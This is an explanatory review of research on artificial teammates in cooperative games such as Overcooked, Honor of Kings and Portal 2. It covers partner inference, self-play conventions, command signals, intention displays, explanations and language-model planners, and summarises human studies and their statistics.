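Suppose a partner is one of two types, and each action is twice as probable under its true type. After 20 actions, Bayes' rule alone puts the odds at about a million to one. If the partner then switches type, the odds take another 20 actions to return to even. With α at 0.1, the weight of the less likely type levels off at about 9%, and if the partner switches to that type, it becomes the more likely one after three actions. When the researchers replaced a simulated partner halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without the sharing step failed to update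 its belief and scored less in the second half.

In the human study, 119 people each played three four-minute games in one kitchen, with a different agent each time. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly more than teams with either of the other two agents. Players also rated the fluency and trustworthiness of TALENTS significantly higher than those of one other agent, which had trained against a varied population without sorting it into types. Its ratings were also higher than GAMMA's, but not significantly.

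The types cover only behaviour that resembles the recordings. TALENTS also did badly in Forced Coordination, where it averaged 57 points with simulated partners when trained on the most varied population, compared with 79 for the rival without types. The developers attribute this to weak training partners, with whom the agent seldom completed a dish and so had little success to learn from. They also had to slow the agents down for the human study, because people take three or four actions in the time the game allows for ten.

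The agent in *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) does not use types. Its transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, takes a record of the last five games with the current partner and predicts what an agent trained specially for that partner would do next. The network does not change during play. It learned from 36 such specialists, each paired with an artificial cook that had its own preferences, such as an aversion to picking up dishes.

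In one study, 36 people played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. Teams with one of the agents, CooT, averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53.0 for the next best agent, and 18 participants chose it as the best partner. Participants rated CooT only slightly more adaptive than the runner-up, at 3.1 against 2.9.

CooT adapts over several games, whereas TALENTS adapts within one. After switching to a new simulated partner, CooT took one to six games to recover. It performed worse when given more than five past games, probably because the older ones no longer reflected how the partner was playing.

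The study also shows that testing agents only with each other can give misleading results. In the same layout, an agent called HSP averaged 41 points with artificial partners, compared with 38 for CooT and 26 for an agent that simply imitated the specialists. With people, HSP scored lowest and the imitator scored 51.

### Readable movement

The person has to make the same kind of inference about the agent's goal, but without calculating the probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the agent's actions should be easier for her to read when they are much more probable under its real goal than under the alternatives.

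The agent can often order its tasks to make its intentions clearer without taking longer. If it needs both bread and beef, and either order takes the same time, it should fetch the beef first. The person then learns several seconds sooner that it isn't making a lettuce burger.

A person can learn how likely an agent is to take an action when it has a particular goal only if the agent behaves in roughly the same way each time. If the agent picks up lettuce half the time regardless of which dish it is making, seeing it pick up lettuce doesn't help the person infer the dish.

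When an agent reverses an action, it cancels what the person had inferred from that action. Suppose a step towards the beef triples the odds that the agent is making a beef burger, and a step back divides them by three. Two time steps later, the person's estimate is back where it started, and she may already have gone for the lettuce in response to the first step. Wang, Wu and colleagues call an action that undoes the previous one a shuffle, and they count shuffles as a sign of poor coordination. Pairs of their agents averaged about one shuffle per game, against 17 for pairs that picked the quickest job without considering each other. In one recurring pattern, two cooks trying to pass each other both stepped left, then both right, over and over. Some reversals help, such as backing out of a corridor to let the person through.

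An agent that commits early to a job is easier to read, but it has to choose before it has learned much about the player. If it waits to see what she does, it can fit in with her better, but in the meantime she can't tell what it intends, and if she waits too, no cooking gets done. Unless it displays its next job on the screen, the agent has to balance showing its own intention with finding out hers.

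### Habits from self-play

The intentions of agents trained only with copies of themselves are especially hard to infer. This training, called self-play, had produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues explained in 2019 why that success might not carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, the agent prepares for its opponent's best reply, so a human mistake can only help it. In their example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points because it assumes its partner will pick the best option. When the partner picks another one, the agent gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

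Self-play also rewards arbitrary habits, since any habit works as long as both copies have it. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, where agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. No human player would immediately understand that. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found similar habits in the Coordination Ring kitchen. When self-play agents started in the same corner holding an onion, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise, so two cooks with opposite habits would meet head-on.

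In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly such habits work with new partners. They used a kitchen with three possible salads, each of which needs an ingredient from each cook's side. Agents that had trained together completed every dish with their own partners but only 18.75% with agents they hadn't trained with. Even two agents that had settled on the same salad often failed. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to private signals that developed in training. Some of the failures may instead have come from agents reaching situations they had never practised, which caused most of the drop in score in the *OvercookedV2* experiment.

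To address this, Carroll and colleagues trained an agent to play with a model that imitated recorded human players. With real people, this agent did better than the self-play agents in most layouts, and significantly better in some. The model predicted these new players' actions poorly, so even a rough picture of human behaviour seems better than assuming that people play like the agent.

### When both players adapt

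Unlike an imitation of recorded play, a person adapts to the agent. When both teammates adapt to each other, they can fail to settle on a plan. Suppose two cooks both go for the lettuce while the beef also needs attention. Both notice the duplication and switch to the beef, then see that they have clashed again and switch back.

If the person switches with probability p and the agent with probability q, the chance that they end up on different jobs is

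p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The chance that exactly one cook switches is zero if both always switch or both always stay, and one half if each is equally likely to do either. It reaches 1 only when one cook always switches and the other never does, so a leader and a follower do better than two equally obliging cooks.

According to Biswas and colleagues, Loftin and Oliehoek proved in 2022 that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. They suggested a hierarchy as a way out, with each level reasoning about the one below. NestRL trains agents in such a hierarchy:

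- **Level 0** agents follow fixed rules written by the researchers and do not adapt to the partner.
- **Level 1** agents train with level 0 agents. Because they can't tell at first which salad the partner will make, they learn to wait. They committed to a recipe after the partner in 85.5% of episodes.
- **Level 2** agents train with level 1 agents, which no longer change. Since these partners wait, the level 2 agents learn to go first. They committed before their partner in 79.6% of episodes and typically picked up their first ingredient at step 4. In the episodes they led, the partner adopted their recipe 84% of the time.

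The researchers did not program any agent to lead or follow. Agents at each level train with partners that have stopped learning, so they can't develop a private code together.

When partners could make only some of the salads, the level 2 agents learned to probe by picking up one ingredient and holding it. A partner that could make the salad with that ingredient typically fetched the matching ingredient after 12 steps, and one that couldn't took 29. In 61% of the episodes where the probe was unsuitable, the agent switched to a recipe that the partner could make. Only 21% of the episodes with such a switch succeeded, but none of the others did.

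Biswas and colleagues then tested the level 2 NestRL agent with 25 people, who each played two five-episode rounds with it and two with PACE, an agent that adapts by working out which of its training partners a new partner resembles. Teams delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Deliveries became more frequent during a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. People also felt less time pressure with NestRL and rated it more adaptive. They did not rate it significantly more proactive, although leading had set it apart in simulation.

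The order of training seems to matter more than the design of the agent. When Biswas and colleagues trained PACE in the same nested way as NestRL, its success rate with simulated adaptive partners rose from 56% to 83%, about the same as NestRL's 82%.

### Steering the team and varying the kitchen

Researchers often prepare an agent for unfamiliar teammates by training it with as many different partners as possible. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue that this can produce an agent that can work with any partner but does nothing to improve how the team works. They propose a three-stage method called influence-based team steering.

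The first builds a pool of artificial teams, in which agents earn extra reward for actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more probable. If putting an onion within reach raises the chance of a follow-up from 0.3 to 0.7, the bonus is 0.4. In the second stage, a neural network learns to recognise which team in the pool a stretch of play resembles. In the third, the agent earns a bonus when play comes to resemble the better teams more closely. The quality of the current play is

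Q = Σ p(m) × S(m)

where p(m) is the resemblance to team m and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the pool holds two teams with scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If current play resembles them with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, Q is 0.42. If the probabilities shift to 0.6 and 0.4 over the next few steps, Q rises to 0.66 and the bonus is 0.24.

Sheng and Paleja recruited 30 people. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other 20 formed ten teams of two people and one agent. Every team played three kitchens with each of three agents. The steering agent scored significantly more than both rivals in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size:

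| Kitchen and team | Steering agent | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

MEP and GAMMA both rely on varied training partners. In the Pipeline kitchen, ingredients pass through many steps before the first reward, so one would expect extra guidance in training to help most there. But with only ten teams of each size, the study could easily have missed smaller effects in the other kitchens.

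The game also waited for every player to choose an action before continuing, so nobody had to infer a teammate's intentions under time pressure. The researchers forbade talking but did not control gestures or glances, which may have helped the pairs of people. Players still trusted the agents less than their human teammates.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained a set of agents by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens, saving early, middle and late versions of each so that the set included beginners. Then they trained a new agent, CECP, with these partners, again in many kitchens. CECP also had to predict the next state of the game. Doing this well requires anticipating the partner's move, because that move also changes the kitchen.

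In Zhang, Liang and colleagues' human study, 73 people played a short game with each of six agents in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Teams with CECP had the highest average score, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of its rivals had trained in both. People also found it more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way. Variety among its training partners can't be the whole explanation, because by the researchers' own measure those partners were less varied than those of two rivals.

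CECP mostly inferred its partner's skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent holds an onion, the upper pot needs one more and the nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the nearer pot, as if expecting the partner to add the last onion. With a weak partner, it goes to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. Its estimate of people's skill loosely matched the experience they reported. The researchers did not find that it represented a partner's detailed intentions, such as which pot the partner was heading for, so an agent can apparently be a good teammate without knowing them.

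### Ambiguous moves and hidden teammates

Even a perfect calculation reveals little about a teammate's intentions when its first move is ambiguous. In one of the scenes that Wang, Wu and colleagues showed people, a cook carries a chopped tomato towards a counter. The cook may be about to put it on a plate, or may just want free hands to chop lettuce. The next few steps show which, but by then the cook's teammate may have already chosen what to do. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) reports a related limit, that knowing what a partner can do was not enough to predict its behaviour when several strategies were equally good.

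An agent can sometimes help without guessing its teammate's goal. After the person in the worked example fetches beef, the agent can bring a plate and bread while it waits for her next move, because all three burgers need them. If it assumed she was making a plain beef burger, which has a probability of 0.55, it would be wrong almost half the time.

Bayes' rule also lets the agent compare only the goals on its list. If the person is fetching beef to hand to the agent, but the list contains only burgers she might make herself, the agent will still give those burgers probabilities that add up to 1 and rate one of them the most likely.

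Inferring a partner's intentions is harder when the partner is out of sight. On an open floor, a cook who can move one square per time step could be on any of 25 squares three steps after the agent last saw her, and on any of 85 after six. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, built an agent called PIP for a burrito kitchen in which each cook sees only the surrounding 7 × 7 squares. PIP separately estimates where the hidden partner is and what the partner will do, both in the next few steps and in general. These estimates changed PIP's moves most when the partner had recently disappeared, and improved its score most with partners who spent the most time out of view.

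In one study, 66 people each played a two-minute game with each agent, with the same narrow view of the kitchen as the agents. Teams with PIP averaged 476.0 points, compared with 355.7 for teams with GAMMA and 370.4 for teams with GOAT, and 48 people chose PIP as their favourite. Players also rated PIP as more predictable, at 4.83 out of 7, compared with 3.33 for GAMMA and 3.11 for GOAT, so an agent that keeps track of its partner may also be easier for that partner to predict.

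Letting an agent see everything can make it work less well with a partner who cannot. When Yang and colleagues retrained GOAT with a full view of the kitchen and tested it with partners who still had a narrow one, its average fell from 166 to 103. They suggest that partners with a narrow view sometimes stop or wander about because they are unsure where their teammate is, and that GOAT had never encountered this behaviour in training. To read a person's movements correctly, an agent may also need to consider what that person can see. A cook who stands still beside the pan could be waiting for the beef or wondering where the agent has gone.

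## Pings, commands and intention displays

A player can signal a plan through an action and get no useful response. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, two cooks save a lot of walking if one puts onions on the middle counter for the other to pick up. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tried this with an agent that Carroll and colleagues had released. After the person put an ingredient on the counter at the start, the agent froze for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the team scored 0. When the person instead carried everything round the ring, as the agent did, the team scored 40.

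A button for "take this" might have saved the first plan, provided the developers had trained the agent to respond to it. The meaning of such a signal is fixed before the game starts, so players don't have to compose a sentence during play and the program doesn't have to interpret one. But players can only send the messages the developers thought to include. The agent can use fixed signals too, by sending its own commands or using an intention display, which shows on screen what it is about to do.

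### Voice and pings between people

*Investigating the Impact of Cooperative Communication Mechanics on Player Performance* (Vaddi, Toups and colleagues, 2016) compared fixed signals with voice among human players of *Portal 2*, a puzzle game for two people. Each player has a gun that makes portals, linked openings that characters and objects can pass through. The pair must escape a series of test chambers, and some steps need both players, such as pressing two buttons at the same time.

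The game has two kinds of ping. A look ping, which means only "look here", marks a spot for several seconds. If the partner is facing the other way, a sign at the edge of their screen shows where the spot is. A timer ping marks a spot and adds a three-second countdown that ends in "GO". Players can also make gestures, such as a thumbs-up, but only 15% of the teams used them, and only to celebrate finishing a chamber.

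Twenty pairs, nearly all of them friends, played from separate rooms. Each pair played four chambers for up to 30 minutes each, with voice in one, the game's signals in another, both in a third and neither in the fourth.

Every pair reached the first milestone in every chamber, and they did so significantly faster with voice, or with voice and signals together, than without either. Signals gave no significant advantage, whether used alone or added to voice. The researchers still recommend that designers offer both. Players preferred voice but considered the signals necessary for steps in which each player depended on the other.

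The means of communication made no significant difference to how long pairs took to reach the second milestone. Vaddi and colleagues suggest that the pairs had learned to coordinate by then. However, the comparison covers only the ten pairs who reached this milestone in all four chambers. It leaves out the pairs who got stuck, who may have needed the communication most, and it is so small that it could have missed a real effect.

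The pairs without voice or pings still communicated by firing portals at a spot to get their partner's attention, show a location or express a feeling. The researchers couldn't separate these shots from the ones players needed to solve the puzzle. If these improvised signals partly replaced pings, the experiment would understate the value of pings compared with having no signals at all. For larger teams, *Collective Intelligence Outperforms Individual Talent* (2025), a paper on *League of Legends*, cites earlier evidence that pings improve strategy and performance.

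A "look here" ping is enough between friends because the partner can usually work out what to do at the marked spot. An artificial teammate must be able to do the same, or the signal must contain more information.

### The parts of a meta-command

The agents in Honor of Kings could already fight well, so Gao and colleagues designed signals for larger decisions, such as whether to attack a monster or defend one of the paths to the base. They write each decision as a meta-command with three parts, ⟨L, E, T⟩:

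- **L**, the location, is one of 144 squares on the map.
- **E**, the event, is what to do there. It refers to one of 103 units in the game, which include heroes, monsters and defensive towers.
- **T**, the time limit, is 20 seconds. In recordings of the top 1% of players, 80% of such moves were finished by then.

"Come and kill the dragon" therefore becomes the dragon's square, the dragon and 20 seconds.

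When a player drags a signal button onto the minimap, the game turns this into a standard data record, and a function the researchers wrote by hand reads the record's location and event. The same function, run in reverse, turns an agent's command into a signal on the map, so people receive agents' messages in a form they already know.

The agent generates its own commands using a neural network trained on the experts' recordings. The researchers picked random moments in these recordings and checked where each hero was 20 seconds later and what it was dealing with. They treated this as the command the player had been following, and trained the network to predict it from the situation at the earlier moment.

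This method needs no record of players' signals, which is useful because experts often act on a plan without announcing it. But a hero's later position isn't always where the player meant to go. If a player set off for the dragon, ran into an ambush and fled, her example would train the network to command a retreat instead of an attack on the dragon.

Another network carries out the command. During training it earned the ordinary rewards of the game plus a bonus for getting closer to the target square:

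bonus = distance before the move − distance after the move

The agent earns +1 for moving from five squares away to four, and loses 1 for moving back. The researchers had to decide how heavily to weight this bonus against the ordinary rewards. With a very high weight, the agent completed almost every command but won far fewer games, because it would walk to the square even when that got it killed. With the weight they chose, 16, it completed 82% of commands, about the same as human experts, and won about half its games against the best earlier agents.

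The bonus covers only the location. When an agent accepts a player's command, the system discards the requested event and lets the agent choose what to do on arrival. Gao and colleagues explain that there are too many possible events to design a reward for each. If a player asks for an attack on the dragon, the agent will go to the dragon's square but may attack an enemy hero there instead.

This arrangement makes it harder for the player to know whether the agent has understood her. In Clark and Brennan's terms, she needs evidence that her message was understood, and the agent's arrival shows only that it understood where to go. If it then attacks something else, she can't tell whether the system dropped her request or the agent found a better option. This probably matters little in a game where the best move at a given spot is usually obvious. It would matter more in a game set in a kitchen,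 where "go to the counter" could mean chopping, passing or getting out of the way.

### Choosing which command to follow

An agent may have several commands to choose from, including its own. A component called the selector estimates how valuable each one is for that agent and picks the command with the highest value, which the agent then follows for 20 seconds. The value depends on the hero, since going to the dragon may be a good idea for one nearby but a waste of time for one at the far end of the map.

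The selector learns from the reward that follows each command:

R = (rewards before reaching L) + β × (rewards from reaching L until the time limit)

The researchers set β to 2, so anything the agent gains at the location counts double. They reason that the event matters more than the journey, since going to the dragon is pointless if there isn't time to kill it.

In a made-up example, a hero would earn 1 point on the way to the dragon and 3 after arriving. If it went to clear a group of weak enemy soldiers instead, it would earn 3 points on the way and 1 after arriving. Both options total 4 points, but R counts points earned after arrival twice, so it is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 for the dragon and 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 for the soldiers.

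The selector also has to consider what happens after the 20 seconds. It aims for the highest expected value of

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

R₀ is the reward for the present command, R₁ for the next one, and so on. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the next command would be worth 4 after the dragon but 8 after the soldiers, the total over two commands is 7 + 0.9 × 4 = 10.6 for the dragon and 5 + 0.9 × 8 = 12.2 for the soldiers. The soldiers are now the better choice, perhaps because fighting the dragon would leave the hero too weak to do much afterwards.

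Gao and colleagues first tested the selector in teams made up only of agents, playing against the best earlier agent. Teams that used it won 57.8% of their matches, compared with 49.2% for teams that didn't communicate, 39.5% for teams whose members always followed the nearest command, and 18.5% for teams that picked commands at random. Even sensible commands evidently help a team little if it can't tell which ones to follow.

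### The test with 30 players

The researchers then recruited 30 experienced players, 15 from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30%. They played in teams of five with one of three types of agent at a time, without being told which type. One type didn't communicate, one chose commands at random and one used the selector. The opponents were always five agents that didn't communicate. To make the agents' reactions more human, the researchers lengthened the agents' delays in noticing events and in responding to them.

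People could send a command whenever they liked. In teams with communicating agents, one agent sent a command to a human teammate every 20 seconds. The agents couldn't send commands to each other, so any benefit had to come from communication with people.

| Team | No communication | Random choice | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general-level player, four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One high-level player, four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
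| Two high-level players, three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three high-level players, two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

Win rates fall from the second row to the last because each added person replaces an agent, and the agents fight better than people. In every row, the selector did best and random choice did worst.

The three types rank in the same order in all four rows, which is much less likely to be due to chance than the individual differences are. If the 15 high-level players each split their 20 matches evenly between the types, each figure in the second row is based on about 100 matches. Chance alone would then produce a gap as large as the one between 42% and 54% about one time in eleven.

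The experiment also changed both directions of communication at once. With the selector, agents responded to people's commands and sent people sensible commands. A designer with the resources for only one direction can't tell from the win rates which helped more.

Response rates give a rough indication of how readily each side followed the other's commands. Agents with the selector followed 73.05% of commands from high-level players, close to the 74.91% that high-level players followed from each other, but only 61.17% of commands from general-level players. High-level players followed 78.50% of the selector agents' commands, and general-level players followed 73.43%. When the commands came from agents that chose at random, the rates were 35.69% and 41.07%.

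Rosero and colleagues proposed measuring communication quality by the share of a player's commands that her teammate accepts. By this measure, an agent with the selector communicates worse with weaker players, yet it raised their win rate by 14 percentage points. Some of the commands it ignored were probably bad. Because the agents replace the requested event, even a command that counts as followed may not have led to what the player wanted.

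Players also rated their teammates from 1 to 5. Agents that chose at random scored slightly higher than silent agents for how reasonably they responded to commands, at 2.7 against 2.3 among general-level players. But the same players rated the random agents 1.3 overall, compared with 2.7 for the silent agents and 4.3 for agents with the selector. Players apparently gave some credit for any response, but not enough to make up for losing.

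The method has two practical limits. Training the network that carries out commands took 560 GPUs and 63,000 CPUs for two days, which few research groups can afford. The command format also suits games of this type, where "go there and do what's best" is a useful order, but Gao and colleagues say it can't be carried over directly to shooters. They suggest natural language as a more general format. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) partly adopts this approach in the shooter *Arena Breakout: Infinite*. The player speaks freely, but the system converts each order into a fixed action, so "Stay on me" makes the teammate follow the player. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, also lists PUBG Ally, a teammate in a commercial shooter that replies to the player.

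### Showing what the agent is about to do

An intention display gives the player information she would otherwise have to infer from the agent's movements. It isn't a request for action. Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, tested one in a version of Overcooked with soups made of onions and tomatoes. Sixty people each played 50 rounds of 50 seconds, in ten kitchens. The researchers rotated or flipped the kitchens between blocks of rounds so that people couldn't memorise them.

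Half of the players saw the agent's intentions at three levels, and the other half saw the ordinary game. The researchers took the levels from a philosophical theory of action. A distal intention is the overall goal, a proximal intention is the current step towards it, and a motor intention is the movement itself. In the kitchen, these correspond roughly to which soup the agent is making, which item it will fetch and which way it will move. The agent was a simple planning program that followed the same rules for everyone.

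At the end, players rated 23 statements from Hoffman's work on fluency, which the researchers grouped into four scales.

| Measure | Effect of the display | p |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent | higher | 0.028 |
| Agent's perceived contribution | higher | 0.019 |
| Fluency | higher, but not significantly | 0.056 |
| Working alliance | no significant effect | |
| Team score | no significant effect | 0.370 |
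| Player's key presses | fewer | 0.046 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the display had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will fall below 0.05 by chance. With four independent tests and no real effects, that probability is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

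The usual simple correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0125 for the four scales. Neither trust nor perceived contribution would meet it. The correction is strict, and two false positives in four independent tests would be unusual, with a probability of about 1.4%. But these tests weren't independent, because people who trusted the agent more also tended to rate its fluency and contribution higher. The key-press result is even weaker evidence because it came from an exploratory analysis. On its own, the experiment gives a reason to look for an effect on trust but doesn't demonstrate one.

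*Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation*, by Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari, reports a second experiment, in which 68 people could now pass items to the agent. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the earlier study. Players who saw the agent's intentions again trusted it more (p = 0.047). They also devoted a larger share of their actions to passing it items (p = 0.003), but their teams scored significantly lower.

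### Whether the agent deserved the extra trust

One favourable interpretation is that the display made people better partners. In the first experiment, they pressed fewer keys while performing about as many useful actions, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. Presumably they spent less time stepping out of the agent's way or starting jobs it was already doing. In the second, they passed the agent more ingredients, as a cooperative teammate would.

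The scores support a less favourable reading. In the first experiment, teams scored less when the agent did a larger share of the work, so relying on it was not a good strategy. The display raised the agent's perceived contribution more than its actual contribution. In the second experiment, people gave more of their effort to a partner that couldn't make good use of it, which lowered the team's score. Berberian and colleagues think the agent's poor performance probably explains why the display didn't help.

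The two readings are compatible. Knowing that the agent is about to fetch a tomato helps the player avoid a collision, but it doesn't help her judge whether fetching a tomato is sensible. She may be right to trust that the agent will do what the display shows, but that is no reason to trust it to choose well. Well-calibrated trust should rise more for a good agent than for a bad one, and neither experiment varied the agent's quality.

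A third experiment, with 100 people, measured players' sense of control and responsibility. In half of the games, both cooks could reach every ingredient. In the other half, only the person could reach some of the ingredients, so the team could not succeed unless the person took part. In those games, players who saw the agent's intentions felt more responsible for the result, and their sense of control corresponded more closely to how well the game had gone. This is evidence against the idea that a display leads people to leave everything to the agent.

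### Predicting an agent that has no plan

Le Guillou and colleagues' agent made plans that could be displayed, but many agents trained by trial and error choose only one move at a time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* by training a separate neural network to predict the agent's next three moves from the last ten time steps. The network learned from recordings of the agent playing with various artificial partners. The game drew the predicted moves on the kitchen floor as arrows that got gradually fainter.

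Eighty-seven people took part, in three groups. One group saw the predictions, one saw random arrows without being told they were random, and one saw no arrows. Everyone played in five kitchens with two agents, one trained by self-play and the other trained with a varied set of partners.

The predictions significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens, even after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. They helped with both agents. Random arrows didn't help, so the gain came from the information rather than from having something extra on the screen. In the fifth kitchen, Clear Division, most teams adopted the obvious split, with one cook filling the pots and the other serving. The cooks hardly ever crossed paths, so there was little left to predict.

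The game ran at five time steps per second, so seeing three moves ahead gave the player only 0.6 seconds' notice. That can be enough to show which way the agent is about to go around a counter. In one situation, the agent trained with varied partners took the upper route, while the self-play agent took the lower one even though the person was standing in its way. Someone new to the agents could hardly have guessed which route each would take. The predictions didn't have to be perfect; in games with people, between 60% and 87% of the predicted moves were correct, depending on the agent and the kitchen.

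These results are almost the reverse of Le Guillou and colleagues'. In this study, scores rose and players felt better able to predict the agent, but they weren't significantly more satisfied with it as a teammate. The studies differ in too many ways to say why. Le Guillou and colleagues used a weaker agent, displayed more information and ran the game twice as fast. Their players may have had less to gain from coordinating with the agent and less time to read the display.

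People who saw random arrows tended to rate their satisfaction with them at 3 or 4 out of 7. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody could compare the random arrows with real predictions, and that people often choose a middling score when they have no basis for comparison. Still, players evidently don't reject a useless display outright, so designers have reason to check its accuracy themselves instead of relying on complaints.

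### Explanations that compete for attention

A display can also show why the agent acts as it does. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of doing this in Minecraft. A person and an agent worked together on a house made from 89 objects. The agent gathered materials, made tools and left spare items in a shared chest, but only the person could build.

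The agent followed small decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no questions about the game that lead to an action. In one version, the screen showed only the chosen action, in a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood". In another, it showed the whole tree with the current path highlighted. A third version gave no explanation, though players could always see the game from the agent's viewpoint.

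In the first of two studies, 48 people watched recorded play that stopped every two minutes for questions about the current situation, how the agent made decisions and what it would do next. Both explanations helped people understand the agent's decisions, and the tree also helped them predict its behaviour. Neither improved their answers about the current situation, which they could already see.

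In the second study, 30 people built the house themselves, once with each version. The researchers told them they were playing with three different agents, but the agent's programming was the same each time. All the players had at least 20 hours' experience of the game, but their times for building the house alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers classed 13 players as novices and 17 as experts.

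- **Novices** finished significantly faster with the short phrases than with no explanation or with the tree. The tree gave them no advantage over having no explanation.
- **Experts** took significantly longer when they had an explanation. They were also slower when the screen showed how the agent was interpreting their behaviour as well as how it chose its own actions.

The tree had given viewers the best understanding of the agent, but it didn't speed up either group of players, probably because viewers had nothing else to do. A player has to look away from the house to read the tree, and an expert may already have a good idea of what a helpful teammate will do next. The division into novices and experts came from the data, and both groups were small, so the result needs repeating with groups chosen in advance.

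Compared with the agent that gave no explanation, both novices and experts rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate, and felt closer to it. As with Le Guillou and colleagues' display, people thought more highly of an agent that revealed more about itself, whether or not the team performed better.

If reading during play is the problem, explanations can be moved to the breaks between games. Paleja, Chang and colleagues did this in a 2024 study in which 50 people, in five groups of ten, played Overcooked four times in each of two kitchens. The first group could edit the agent's decision tree between games, for instance by adding a question or changing an action. In the second group, the agent retrained itself for five minutes on the person's recent play and then displayed its new tree. The third group could look at a fixed tree, and the fourth played with the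 same agent without seeing the tree. The fifth played with a neural network that had trained with varied partners and came with no explanation.

Seeing the fixed tree made no significant difference to the score. In the kitchen where mixed soups of onions and tomatoes were worth more than simple ones, people who edited the tree reached higher scores than those who could only look at it, and they improved over the four games. The teams whose agent retrained itself also improved. In the other kitchen, Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly.

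The neural network group had the best results overall, scoring significantly more than every other group in Forced Coordination and more than every group except the tree editors in the kitchen with mixed soups. But the network was better to begin with. With artificial partners in that kitchen, it averaged 295 points and the tree agent averaged 171, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanation. Paleja and colleagues found no significant difference in how players rated the network and the tree they could edit, although ten people per group is too few to rule out a difference.

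All the teams in the mixed-soup kitchen fell well short of 408 points, the score of two scripted cooks who passed ingredients to each other across the counter. Two scripted cooks working separately scored 306. Players who edited the agent's decision tree could have taught it to pass ingredients, since "place ingredient on counter" was one of the available actions. But they had only three breaks to work this out, and many found the editor hard to use. Those who already knew about decision trees improved the most.

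## Artificial teammates that talk during play

A player who can speak to her teammate can make requests that aren't on a menu, such as asking it to clear the second floor or hide behind a particular tree. But the program then has to work out what she meant, and the language models that do this well are too slow to also choose every move. In a kitchen game that runs at five time steps per second, an agent would miss three moves each time it waited 0.6 seconds for a language model, and in a shooter it might be killed while waiting.

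Developers therefore split the teammate's software into two parts. A slow part, usually a language model, interprets speech and makes plans, while a fast part moves, aims and reacts without waiting for the slow one.

### Fast control and slow planning

*AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without a fast part. The researchers had an AI model play the spaceship game *Praxis Fighter X* in real time. In the usual set-up, the model sent one action each time the program called it, and the action arrived after the ship was lost. Restarting the game didn't help. The researchers' system instead lets the model start a small control program that keeps playing until an event calls for a new decision. After three losses, one of these programs took over and won 86 seconds into the session. The model played alone, but an artificial teammate that also has to hold a conversation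 faces at least the same problem.

*JEV-Star* (2026) adds a language model to a fast controller for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. On one map, the controller lost all three battles by itself but won two of three when GPT-6 did the planning. In one pair of battles, each side started with 22 units. The controller lost after 12 seconds by itself, but won after 21 seconds with a plan to put infantry in front, support the tanks and heal the wounded. These results illustrate how a planner can help, but three battles on one of 35 maps are too few to show how often it does.

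A plan can also be out of date when it arrives. Suppose that something important enough to change the plan happens at random, once every 5 seconds on average. The chance of at least one such event during a delay of L seconds is

1 − e^(−L/5)

This is 11% for a delay of 0.6 seconds and 45% for 3 seconds. The fast part can keep the agent alive until the next plan arrives, but it can't correct an outdated one.

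In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), the slow part is a language model that only chooses tactics for a squad of enemy soldiers. Every five seconds, a program requests a tactic, and the model returns one digit that means surround, attack, flank or retreat. If the answer is unusable, the squad keeps its previous tactic. The program waits up to 40 seconds for an answer, so the soldiers could keep flanking for some time after it stopped making sense, but they would never stand still. A teammate that takes spoken orders needs far more than four commands to pass from its slow part to its fast part, and the fast part has to be able to carry out all of them.

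In 2023, Jijia Liu and colleagues built the hierarchical language agent, which plays Overcooked with a person and has three parts that run at different speeds. A large language model talks with the player and infers what they want, a smaller one picks the next job, and a conventional program turns that job into individual moves. In tests with people, the agent cooperated better and responded faster than versions that used only one of the two language models.

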